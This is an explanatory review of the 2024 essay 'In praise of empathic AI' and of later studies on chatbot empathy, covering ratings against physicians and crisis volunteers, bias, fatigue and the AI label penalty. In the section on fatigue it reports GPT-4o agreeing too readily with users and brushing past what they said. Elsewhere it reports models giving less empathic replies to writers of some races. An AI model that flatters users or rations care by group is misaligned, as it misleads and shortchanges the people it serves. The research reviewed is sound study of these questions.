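# "In praise of empathic AI" by Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom (2024): its argument and how it has held up

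## What does the essay claim, and what question does it leave aside?

*In praise of empathic AI* is a three-page essay about chatbots that offer people understanding and comfort. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom wrote it with the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it online in December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and in print in February 2024, in its "Science & Society" section. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

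The authors argue that a chatbot's words of understanding and care could improve people's lives, whether or not the chatbot feels anything. They draw on other researchers' studies and describe some informal tests of their own on ChatGPT, but they ran no formal experiment. They also name several serious risks and ask for more research. In spring 2024, Cameron told Penn State, his university, that the essay was a "short little think piece" and a conversation starter, which is a fair description.

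### Four authors who had disagreed

Inzlicht and colleagues call themselves "an unusual group of collaborators" because they had argued in public about what empathy is, what its limits are and whether to be for or against it. Bloom was against it. His 2014 *Boston Review* essay, "Against Empathy", called empathy "a poor guide" for anyone who wants to do good, as Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* reported at the time. He used the word narrowly, to mean feeling what you think another person feels. *Empathy and Its Discontents* (Bloom, 2017) argued that empathy in this sense focuses on a few people regardless of how many are affected, is open to bias, and can lead to cruelty and burnout. Bloom recommended compassion instead, a cooler concern for other people's welfare.

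Inzlicht, of the University of Toronto, and Cameron took the other side. In *Does empathy have limits*, a review of Bloom's book written with William Cunningham, they argued that the limits are more apparent than real, because people trade empathy off against other goals. Two years later, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, including Inzlicht, tested this in *Empathy is hard work* (2019). Across 11 studies, 1,204 participants made a series of free choices between a situation that called for empathy and one that did not. They tended to avoid empathy, and the avoidance was associated with finding it effortful, unpleasant and hard to do well. The avoidance disappeared when the experimenters raised people's sense that they could do it well, which counts against the idea that empathy simply runs out.

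D'Cruz came to the subject from elsewhere. He is a philosopher at the University at Albany who writes on trust, promises, character and self-deception.

Both sides of the older debate agreed that human empathy falls short, but they disagreed about why. Bloom argued that empathy is partial by nature, while Cameron and Inzlicht argued that people ration it because it takes effort. On either view, many people who need a sympathetic hearing will not get one, so a source that neither tires nor favours some people over others should interest both sides. Whether ChatGPT is such a source is an empirical question, and the paper's evidence on it was mostly informal.

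### Expressed and felt empathy

Psychologists have never agreed on what empathy is (Mark Davis, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, 2026). Inzlicht and colleagues divide it into three components. Experience sharing is feeling some of what another person feels. Perspective taking is working out what another person thinks and feels from their point of view. Empathic concern, or compassion, is caring about another person's suffering and wanting to relieve it.

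A person can have one of these components without the others. A swindler, for example, may be excellent at perspective taking and have no concern for the victim. The quarrel with Bloom had been largely about experience sharing, which was his main target and the component that Cameron and colleagues studied in their experiments. The essay's definition includes all three components, which leaves room for people who disagree about one of them.

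A person or a program can also produce a message that conveys all three components without having any of them. The authors therefore use what they call the more neutral term, "expressions of empathy", for words or behaviour that convey understanding and care, whether or not their source is empathic. They set aside felt empathy, which includes an inner experience such as sharing someone's grief. Some scholars hold that LLMs are not empathic and perhaps never can be, but the authors write that this "is not a debate we will engage in here."

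They are not perfectly neutral, though. They repeatedly write that AI "simulates" empathy, and a simulation of empathy is presumably not the real thing. They also argue that companies must tell users they are talking to a machine, on the grounds that it "by most intuitions, has no real emotions". Cameron said more bluntly in his Penn State interview that AI "lacks the essence of real empathy". So the authors seem to lean towards the view that chatbots feel nothing, but they don't argue for it because they think their case holds either way.

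### The argument, step by step

That case has four steps.

1. Feeling heard, understood and cared for is good for people.
2. An expression of empathy can produce that feeling in its recipient, the person to whom someone or something expresses it.
3. LLMs express empathy well.
4. LLMs could therefore raise human welfare, provided that people manage the risks.

The essay cites one study for the first step of its argument. Depow and colleagues (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, questioned 246 US adults repeatedly as they went about their days. Participants reported about nine opportunities to empathize per day, and empathy was generally associated with greater well-being. This is a correlation, and participants mostly empathized with people very close to them. The study makes the first step plausible for family and friends but tells us little about whether empathy from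 a program would have the same benefit.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the authors support by comparing chatbots to fiction. Viewers become attached to a television character they know is invented, and people may likewise feel cared for by a chatbot they know is a chatbot. In the same interview, Cameron added books, films and sports teams, and asked who is to judge that such "empathy" does not matter to the person who receives it. The analogy is weak in one respect, because someone who confides in a chatbot may want it to care about them, whereas viewers do not usually expect that of a character they love.

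The authors leave aside whether the machine feels anything. They still have to address whether recipients get less from an expression of empathy when they believe that nobody feels anything behind it, and they treat this as a question for experiments to settle. If the answer were a firm yes, the second step of the argument would fail for every user who knew the truth, and the authors insist that users must know it.

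For the third step, the authors cite a study in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to patients above those of physicians, and they add their own trials. The fourth step is conditional, and they spend close to a third of the essay on the condition, discussing risks that include manipulation and the weakening of people's own capacity to empathize. They write "We praise empathic AI", but they also call something an open question four times in three pages, and they conclude that they are "intrigued" and would welcome serious investigation into how to design such systems well.

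Most research on empathy has studied the person who provides it, and the early comparisons of AI with humans relied on third-party raters, who judge empathic messages meant for someone else. A rater may admire a message that would leave its recipient unmoved. In a separate box, Inzlicht and colleagues therefore call for research that starts with recipients and asks whether they feel listened to, understood and cared for, both in the moment and as a relationship develops. They also want to know when expressions of empathy improve well-being and when they reduce it. Medical researchers have set a precedent by studying how physicians' empathy affects patients. The essay's central assumption is that a well-written message can make its recipient feel cared for, and by the authors' own account this still needed testing.

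Inzlicht (2024) later gave a franker account of the motive in *The Anti-Anti Approach*, a newsletter post from October of that year. He admitted that the title was clickbait and wrote that the essay was "less about being cheerleaders for AI" than about defending it from criticism that he and his coauthors thought missed the mark. He had in mind the neuroscientist Anat Perry, who had argued in 2023 that AI cannot convey what makes human empathy valuable. That same autumn, a University of Toronto business magazine ran Inzlicht's version of the essay for managers. The text is nearly identical, but the line of praise now begins "On these points", which ties it to the specific advantages listed before it.

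### What D'Cruz thinks about the question left aside

D'Cruz, one of the essay's four authors, had already taken a position on felt empathy. In *The Empathy Gap* (2022), D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney argued that AI can forecast how people will behave but cannot assess whether they are trustworthy, because it cannot take up another person's perspective. Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney published *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* in January 2024, a month before the essay appeared in print. In it they ask what is owed to a person who says, "I see why this looks bad, but my case is different."

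The right in the title of Kidder and colleagues' paper comes from earlier work by Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan on decisions that follow rules drawn from data. It rests on respect for the individual. Kidder and colleagues point to *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that required courts in death penalty cases to consider the individual offender's character and record. The right does not guarantee a favourable verdict, because a judge may listen, make the effort to understand, and still conclude that the person is making excuses.

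Their definition of empathy, which they take from the philosopher Amy Coplan, is stricter than the essay's. It has three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- Affective matching: the empathizer shares the other person's feeling to some degree. Tearing up at the sight of a crying stranger meets this condition but is only emotional contagion, since it involves no grasp of why the stranger is crying.
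- Other-oriented perspective taking: the empathizer imagines the situation as that person, with that person's history. Imagining how you yourself would feel in the same spot does not count.
- Self-other differentiation: the empathizer keeps hold of their own identity and values throughout.

Kidder and colleagues argue that LLMs do not empathize because they have no feelings to match and because they attribute mental states by predicting suitable words, without imagining anyone's point of view. The paper does not discuss how LLMs fare on self-other differentiation, since failing any one condition for empathy is enough to rule it out.

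Kidder and colleagues leave open the possibility that an LLM can treat someone as an exception. They asked GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT, about an employer who had rejected a job candidate because of a gap in employment. The candidate then explained that they had spent that time caring for a terminally ill parent. Asked whether the employer should reconsider if the résumé was otherwise appealing, GPT-4 gave what Kidder and colleagues describe as an "often compassionate-sounding" overview. It listed abilities that caregiving can develop, such as crisis management and resilience, and possible difficulties, such as outdated skills and a need for flexible hours. When they asked what it would do if the choice were its own, it leaned towards reconsidering.

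The three authors admit that a thoughtful manager might say roughly this. They write that if the right to be an exception is only the right to make one's case and have the details count, a sufficiently capable LLM could honour it. It might even be better than humans at making the candidate feel heard.

Kidder and colleagues use another example to show what the candidate could want beyond a correct decision. Suppose a lender decides on loans by picking 0 or 1 at random, and by luck makes the right decision about an applicant whose circumstances really are exceptional. The lender did not honour her right, because her circumstances played no part in the decision. So the way a judge reaches a decision matters, as well as whether the decision is correct.

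They then distinguish three ways of judging a person, such as the job candidate. Correlational prediction compares the candidate with other people on record, for example by checking how past employees with a two-year gap turned out. Theory-based assessment applies general beliefs about how minds cause behaviour, such as that people who give up work to nurse a parent tend to be conscientious, so the gap is no sign of unreliability. Empathy means trying to simulate this particular candidate's point of view, using one's own mind as the model, and looking for whatever sets the case apart from others like it. The paper maintains that LLMs have only correlational prediction, whereas humans can combine all three.

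Kidder and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy cannot replace empathy here. Empathy is a way of gathering evidence, and may turn up an excuse that no written description of the case contains. It also takes effort, and making that effort for someone is a way of showing respect. Bloom had complained that empathy works like a spotlight, picking out one person and leaving everyone else in the dark. Kidder and colleagues, who include D'Cruz, accept the description but reply that judging one person's character requires this narrow focus.

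The argument from respect is stronger than the argument from evidence. The random lender shows that a person's reasons must influence the decision, but in the GPT-4 example the dying parent plainly did influence the answer. To exclude the LLM, Kidder and colleagues must also claim that it can only match a case to similar cases. They infer this from the fact that such models work by predicting text, which does not settle what a model can do with an unusual explanation once it has one. Their human judge is also somewhat idealized. Real managers read applications on paper too, and according to Cameron's own findings they will often avoid the effort of empathy. Kidder and colleagues acknowledge this avoidance and warn against technology that makes it easier. These objections do not affect the argument from respect, which would hold even if the machine were always right. But Kidder and colleagues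 leave for further work whether the effort of empathy has value in itself or only because of what it achieves.

D'Cruz still held this view in August 2026, when he and Perry appeared on a podcast with the musician Sean Ono Lennon. He said it matters to be able to appeal to "another person who also has experiences" (reported by Bump, 2026, in *UAlbany Philosophy Professor Chats AI Ethics, Empathy with Sean Ono Lennon*). He also said "Accuracy isn't everything" about courts that rely on fallible human judgment (reported by Wallace in *Sean Ono Lennon talks human empathy, AI with Harvard fellows*).

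D'Cruz can, for the most part, consistently hold this view and praise empathic AI. The essay is about comforting people, and whether comfort succeeds depends largely on how the recipient feels and fares afterwards. His paper with Kidder and Varshney is about judging people, and a judge can wrong someone who never learns how the decision was made. Schaich Borg and Read make the general point in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different uses of empathic AI require different capabilities. Kidder and colleagues also cite the essay and agree that LLMs are getting better at making people feel seen and heard.

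But the two activities overlap. Someone who tells a chatbot that she was at work when her father died, and asks whether she let him down, wants comfort, and any comforting answer will include a judgment of what she did. The essay allows for this by requiring that empathy come with "moral discernment", though its authors doubt whether AI is capable of it. Kidder and colleagues also write that working to understand a person is a way of caring for them as well as honouring them. If that is true of an employer, it is presumably true of a friend, and a chatbot's comfort would then lack something even if the recipient felt perfectly understood. D'Cruz can accept this and still endorse the essay, which claims only that such comfort could leave people better off.

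## Is AI's empathy as good, tireless and fair as the authors say?

The essay claims that chatbots express empathy very well, that people open up to them more readily than to other people, and that they lack four failings of human empathizers. The evidence that chatbots express empathy well was good in 2023 and is better now, although nearly all of it concerns single written messages. The essay based its claims about tirelessness and fairness on the authors' own conversations with ChatGPT, and later experiments partly contradict those claims.

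### Better answers, but not better diagnoses

The essay's main evidence on quality is a comparison with physicians. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 questions that physicians had answered as volunteers on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale for empathy, ChatGPT averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15.

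The professionals rated the quality of the information in each answer, but Inzlicht and colleagues write that they saw ChatGPT as making "higher quality diagnoses" than physicians. Many of the questions did not call for a diagnosis. One person had swallowed a toothpick and asked how dangerous that was, and another had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. When someone asked about a lump, ChatGPT replied that an accurate diagnosis would require a physical examination. The professionals also did not separately check the answers for accuracy. The study shows that they preferred ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is better than physicians at identifying illnesses.

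ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52, and a volunteer who writes 52 words has probably gone straight to the advice. To test the effect of length, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT with only the longest quarter of the physicians' answers. The evaluators still preferred ChatGPT's, but in only 62.0% of cases, so length seems to explain part of the advantage. The evaluators were also coauthors of the paper, and no patients rated the answers.

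Later studies of Reddit questions have found much the same. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a large online sample rated the chatbot's answers as more empathic than the physicians'. The chatbot's answers contained more validation and more praise for seeking help, and they seemed less hurried. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated physicians' Reddit replies more negatively than those of two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in nine of ten areas. GPT-5 did worse than Gemini on empathy, so the size of the advantage depends on the model.

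Physicians sometimes outperform ChatGPT, as they did when answering questions about medicines in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. Their median answer was 77 words long, compared with ChatGPT's 186. However, the evaluators recognized almost every chatbot answer as AI, which may have affected the scores they gave.

Doctors answering strangers on Reddit don't set a very high bar for empathy. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) set a higher one in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which reports four experiments with 556 raters and hypotheses registered in advance. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of unhappy ones, and had GPT-4 reply to each. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five laypeople, out of ten, whom a panel judged most compassionate. In the other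 two, they came from five volunteers trained to answer calls at a Toronto crisis line.

Raters scored each reply for compassion from 1 to 5. The table gives GPT-4's lead over the human writers.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | Lead when raters did not know the author | Lead when they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | 54 | 0.58 | not tested |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
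| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | not tested | 0.50 |

The lead in the first experiment was 0.73 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. Telling raters who had written each reply cut the lead by more than half in the second and third experiments but did not remove it. In the third, raters chose GPT-4's reply over the volunteer's 74% of the time when they did not know who had written each reply and 62% when they did. The lead was larger for unhappy experiences than for happy ones.

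This is the best evidence for the essay's claim about quality, but only ten people wrote the human responses. Crisis-line volunteers work by telephone, and here they were writing to imaginary people. In a further comparison, raters found them no more compassionate than the selected laypeople, perhaps because a short written message leaves little room to use their training. Ovsyannikova and colleagues again used third-party raters, although the essay had called for studies of recipients.

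Few researchers now dispute the basic finding. Anat Perry, whose criticism helped provoke the essay, co-wrote a 2026 review of such studies with Inzlicht and two others. They call the pattern the "AI advantage", according to the Association for Psychological Science.

### Confiding in a machine

"In praise of empathic AI" also argues that people find it easier to confide in a chatbot because they worry less about being judged. It relies on two experiments that predate ChatGPT.

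Gale Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), had people answer health-screening questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

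Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) asked whether confiding in a chatbot helps people. Participants had a 25-minute conversation with a partner described as either a chatbot or a person. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, disclosing emotions brought psychological and relational benefits whichever partner people believed they had. But a person wrote the replies in both cases, so the experiment isolated the effect of believing that one's partner is a machine. It did not test whether a real chatbot's replies would have helped as much.

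The essay's claim that people will confide in something they take to be a machine is fairly well supported. In 2023, it was still an extrapolation to say that they feel as good afterwards when it really is a machine.

### Strangers and fatigue

The authors based their claim that ChatGPT lacks the usual human failings on their own tests. They gave it prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments and reported the results in an online supplement. This was not a controlled study, and the essay gives no numbers for it. The authors write only that ChatGPT's expressions of empathy "do not seem to suffer" from four tendencies found in humans.

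Participants in Cameron's experiments tended to avoid empathy for strangers, whereas ChatGPT did not. This difference is real but not very informative, because a chatbot replies to whatever anyone types and has no friends to compare a stranger with. A closer comparison would give the model a way to decline.

*Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025) offers a more useful comparison. In the study, 2,586 people read true stories about the best and worst events in students' lives and rated how much empathy they felt, and GPT-4o answered the same questions. The model's ratings were higher on average (3.62 against 3.23 out of 5) and varied less. People's ratings depended heavily on whether they had been through something similar, and GPT-4o's depended on it less. That fits the essay's picture of an impartial empathizer. But the model's ratings correlated only weakly with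 people's (r = 0.25), so they may have varied less partly because it failed to tell one story from another.

Fatigue seems to be the failing a program is least likely to have. Inzlicht and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed empathy without any decline, whereas people grow reluctant over time. But a chatbot can keep producing sympathetic messages after they have lost their effect on the reader. Several groups have now studied longer conversations.

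Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, sorted supportive messages by ten tactics, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice. They compared 322 emotional conversations between people and LLMs with 50 between people. Human supporters repeated a tactic in their next message 27% of the time, compared with 50% to 56% for LLMs. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their messages, depending on the model, and asked questions less often than people did. Users were somewhat less willing to return to the more repetitive conversations.

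The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the two sets of conversations came from different sources and the models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The chatbot messages in *SENSE-7* (2025), one of the collections Zhan and colleagues used, also averaged nearly 1,400 characters, and long messages have room for more tactics, which makes repetition more likely. When Zhan and colleagues trained a small model to vary its tactics, it repeated itself about a quarter less and scored higher on empathy.

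Still, other studies suggest the same. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 29 young Koreans spend about 45 minutes working through 33 increasingly personal questions with GPT-4o. In interviews afterwards, participants often complained that the model agreed with them but ignored what they had said. When one participant told it about becoming depressed during the pandemic, it replied that they seemed to have been through a lot and suggested moving on to the next question. In a second study, with 53 people, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote each reply before sending it. The replies sounded more natural, but the model now tended to agree too readily with users whose personality it had been set up to share.

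In *EmoHarbor* (2026), which used simulated users, a Chinese model, Doubao-Pro, also grew more repetitive as conversations went on. In *SENSE-7*, conversations in which users rated at least one reply as poor averaged 11.7 turns, against 9.5 for the rest. This is weaker evidence of decline than it seems, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a poor reply.

The authors were probably right that ChatGPT does not tire, but its users might, and the authors' own tests were too short to show this.

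### Favouring one's own group

People tend to empathize less with members of other ethnic, racial or religious groups, and sometimes take pleasure in their pain, as the psychologist Mina Cikara and colleagues argued in 2014. The authors found that ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups. Later evidence is mixed, and the results depend a good deal on how researchers run the test.

For the first of two tests of GPT-4 in *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) took 11 posts asking for mental health advice that gave no clue to the writer's identity, and added a race and gender, either outright ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or by a hint such as a hairstyle. The empathy in GPT-4's replies hardly changed, and it changed less than in replies from people, which supports the essay's claim that AI's empathy is fair.

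They then used GPT-4 to infer each writer's race from real posts. Its replies to writers it classified as Black scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than its replies to writers it classified as white or whose race it could not infer. (The paper's abstract gives the upper figure as 13%.) For apparently Asian writers, the gap was 5% to 17%. Ordinary Reddit users showed a similar bias, with replies to apparently Black writers scoring about 11% lower than replies to apparently white ones.

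Real posts differ in more than the writer's race, so some of the gap may reflect what people wrote about. There were also only 47 apparently white writers, and software did the scoring. But people's messages to chatbots vary in the same ways as real posts, and swapping a label in an otherwise identical post could easily miss a bias that depends on how people write. When Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 to take the writer's race, gender and age into account, the significant differences disappeared, though this worked less reliably for other models.

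Two studies from 2025 found group differences in other models:

- Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four LLMs the same emotional experiences but varied the user's stated age, gender and culture, in 315 combinations. Scores were lowest for users from Confucian cultures. Stating only a gender moved one model's scores by between −0.61 and +0.13 on scales from 0 to 2. The effects generally shrank when the description combined several attributes.
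- Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, told LLMs to play a member of some group and estimate how strongly another person felt an emotion. The models gave higher estimates when the two belonged to the same group. For race, the gap was 1.73 standard deviations in a small Llama model and 0.66 in a much larger one. For religion, it fell from 1.97 to slightly below zero.

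Neither result transfers directly to an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. Replying differently to different people may be good judgment rather than bias, and researchers cannot tell which it is from automated scores. Hou and colleagues had to assign their models to a group before the models could favour it, so their result is more relevant to companion apps, where the chatbot often plays a character. Still, it is no longer reasonable to say that LLMs in general express empathy equally. They can do so under some conditions, but they have learned at least some of people's partiality.

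### Breaking the rules for someone you pity

The most striking example of the human failings comes from a study by Daniel Batson and colleagues, *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995). Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for help that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, but only by putting her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the help more.

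The experimenters asked some participants to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. About a third of the objective listeners moved her up, compared with about three quarters of those who imagined her feelings. Both groups had the same information about Sheri and the children they would be passing over, so empathy made the difference.

When the authors tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by such experiments, it declined to give unfair priority to the person it had expressed empathy for, citing norms of fairness. This is only partly reassuring, because Batson's experiment is well known and ChatGPT's training text probably included discussions of its moral. A model can give the approved answer to a familiar dilemma and behave differently when the dilemma is less obvious.

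Something like this happened in the closest later test. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 LLMs, in nearly 52,000 trials, for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described by statistics. In the basic experiment, models deciding how much of $5 to donate gave an average of $4.06 to an individual with a name and a story, and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The difference (d = 0.22) is about twice the average in studies of people, and a large recent replication with people found no effect.

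In another experiment, Raiyan explained the effect to the models before they decided. When asked directly, they defined it correctly about 94% of the time. Yet the explanation reduced what they gave to the statistical victims but not what they gave to the named individual. When the models had to divide $5 between a girl called Rokia and a fund for many victims, Rokia received $2.47 on average and the fund $1.28.

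The models differed very widely, which the averages don't show. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave $4.36 to the individual and $3.18 to the group, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the individual and $3.95 to the group. The models also gave slightly more to named victims in nearby cultures than in distant ones, but one small model accounted for most of that difference.

Raiyan's experiments show that a sympathetic story about one person can sway many LLMs, and that knowing about this bias is not enough to prevent it. They do not replicate Batson's experiments, because giving Rokia an extra dollar breaks no rule and pushes nobody down a list. The authors' observation may well have been accurate for the version of ChatGPT they used, but it is not a safe generalization about AI.

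### An average of human kindness

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, suggests why a program with these flaws can still outscore trained volunteers. LLMs learn from the writing of an enormous number of people, many of whom were consoling someone. Thornton compares the result to the "wisdom of the crowd". In 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses about the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. Their average was very close to the true weight because the high and low guesses mostly cancelled out.

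Consolation may work in a similar way. One person rushes to give advice, another changes the subject, and a third makes a bad joke. A model that has learned from all of them tends to produce what they have in common, which is roughly what most people would recognize as a kind reply. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that averaging "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses". He calls this mechanism mundane and describes the result as "a synthesis of human empathy".

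On this view, AI is "better" at empathy only in the sense that the average of many people's guesses is better than most of the individual guesses. That is enough for the essay's argument, which requires good messages but not superhuman ones. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so errors that most people share remain. This would explain why GPT-4's replies had a racial gap similar to the one in Reddit users' replies. Averaging may also explain why LLMs sound formulaic over a long conversation, since it removes what is distinctive along with the errors.

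Thornton's account is probably incomplete. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further, partly on people's ratings of its replies. In Raiyan's experiments, a Llama model with such training favoured the named victim much more strongly than the version without it (d = 1.38 against 0.47). So LLMs may score well with raters partly because developers have trained them to please raters. Thornton could reply that the raters are human too, so the model has also learned from the crowd what people find consoling.

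His comparison also suggests that AI's advantage should shrink when the right words depend on one person's history, because an average works well when most people in a situation need to hear the same thing. Ayers and Ovsyannikova and their colleagues compared AI with people replying to strangers, so their results don't show how it would compare with a sister or an old friend.

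## Does it matter to people that the machine feels nothing?

Anat Perry's objection to AI empathy, like the essay itself, starts from the recipient. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) observed that people respond well to a chatbot's sympathetic messages until they learn that a chatbot wrote them. She gave two explanations, which Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote to dispute in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*. The first is that people want someone to share their pain or joy, and nobody is sharing it when a program writes the words. The second is that people have limited time and emotional energy, so when they give some to you, they show that you matter to them. Perry argued that AI's sympathy cannot show this because "AI entails no emotional or time cost".

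Perry has since granted that AI can do part of the job. In a talk covered by The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), she said that a chatbot can appraise and discuss emotions, which may help people who need to control their feelings. But she still held that "Empathy is hard work" and that people value it partly for that reason. Cameron, Inzlicht and their colleagues had used the same phrase as the title of their 2019 paper on why people avoid empathizing. They agree with Perry that empathy takes effort, but they see that effort as the reason there is too little of it.

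Inzlicht and colleagues answer Perry partly with their comparison to fiction and partly with the example of Replika, a companion chatbot that then had 2 million users, some of whom regarded it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. They also cite research suggesting that people become more open to AI's advice as they have good experiences with it. They mention that ChatGPT kept telling them it could not share feelings as humans do, and wonder how much such disclaimers matter to users.

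These replies show that some people can feel cared for by a machine, which Perry's wording seems to rule out, but they don't show that most people can. Inzlicht and his colleagues also concede that recipients may feel most cared for when they feel "uniquely important, as if someone willingly made the effort to empathize". A chatbot that gives everyone the same tireless attention may be unable to make anyone feel that way, so two of the advantages they claim for AI could also be weaknesses. They call this "an open empirical question", and several research groups have since tried to answer it.

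### The same words under a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives and gave each a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label of its source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard whether the reply came from a person or an AI.

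People rate a message lower when they believe an AI wrote it, an effect called the AI label penalty. In the largest test of this effect, Perry's own group ran nine studies with 6,282 people (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*). An AI wrote the replies to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

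The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings or caring about them, rather than understanding them. This fits Perry's objection well, since she says a machine cannot share feelings or care. Participants also rated a "human" reply lower if they suspected, without prompting, that its author had used AI. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, they consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

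So the label matters, but Perry made the stronger claim that knowing an AI produced the words "demolishes any potential" for feeling that someone shares your pain or joy. The penalty Yin and colleagues found for the AI label was about as large as the AI's advantage in wording, and the one Ovsyannikova and colleagues found was smaller. Even with the penalty, the AI did no worse than the human writers in either study. Rubin and colleagues also compared an AI with an imaginary person who writes exactly as well as the AI. Most people don't write that well, at least to strangers, so we can't tell from the penalty alone whether someone would be better off with a real human reply.

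At least one study found no penalty for labelling advice as AI-generated. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice that was labelled as human, labelled as AI or given a neutral label. The researchers expected the AI label to lower the ratings, but participants preferred the AI's advice whatever the label. However, 288 participants, about 31%, failed a recall check, and the researchers concede that their labels may have been too easy to overlook. People may also care less about where advice comes from than about where comfort comes from.

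### Choosing the human and rating the AI higher

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what each participant would read. Outside the laboratory, people usually choose whom to confide in. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. They adapted the method from the 2019 experiments on avoiding empathy. Cameron and Inzlicht also co-wrote the essay.

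In the first two studies, each participant read 20 short descriptions of suffering and imagined being in each situation. In one description, you arrive at your parents' house, hoping to finally tell your father how much you care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. Participants then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. They rated how empathic the reply was and how it made them feel, and estimated how much effort had gone into it.

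The third study used 16 situations, half of them happy. It also used better human replies, written by the selected laypeople and crisis-line volunteers in the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI. Later they received up to two replies written for them, one from each source they had chosen.

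| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected laypeople and crisis-line volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

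People tend to choose empathy from a human over empathy from an AI, yet they rate the AI's replies higher when they choose those. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". They found it in all four studies, although the AI's lead in ratings was much smaller in the last two. The lead probably shrank in the third study because the human writers were better.

The preference for humans is consistent but mild. In the second study, 69% of participants chose the human on most trials and 16% chose the AI on most. This is close to the split you would get if every participant had the same 58% chance of choosing the human on each of 20 trials, so it doesn't show two distinct groups. Individuals differed more consistently in the other studies, and in the first and fourth about a quarter of participants mostly chose the AI. Even so, many people seem happy to use both sources, though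 some may have just been curious about the other deck.

The human writers were all strangers to the participants. A stranger's sympathy has less appeal than a friend's, and Cameron said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that he might accept a less skilful reply from someone he knows really well, "even if I know my best friend is not the greatest empathizer". The AI was a stranger too, as Wenger and colleagues point out, and someone who has talked to the same chatbot for a year may feel differently about it. Wenger and colleagues also found that the AI's replies did not reliably rate higher than those of the better human writers on how authentic they felt or how connected the reader felt to their author. These two ratings probably come closest to what Perry means.

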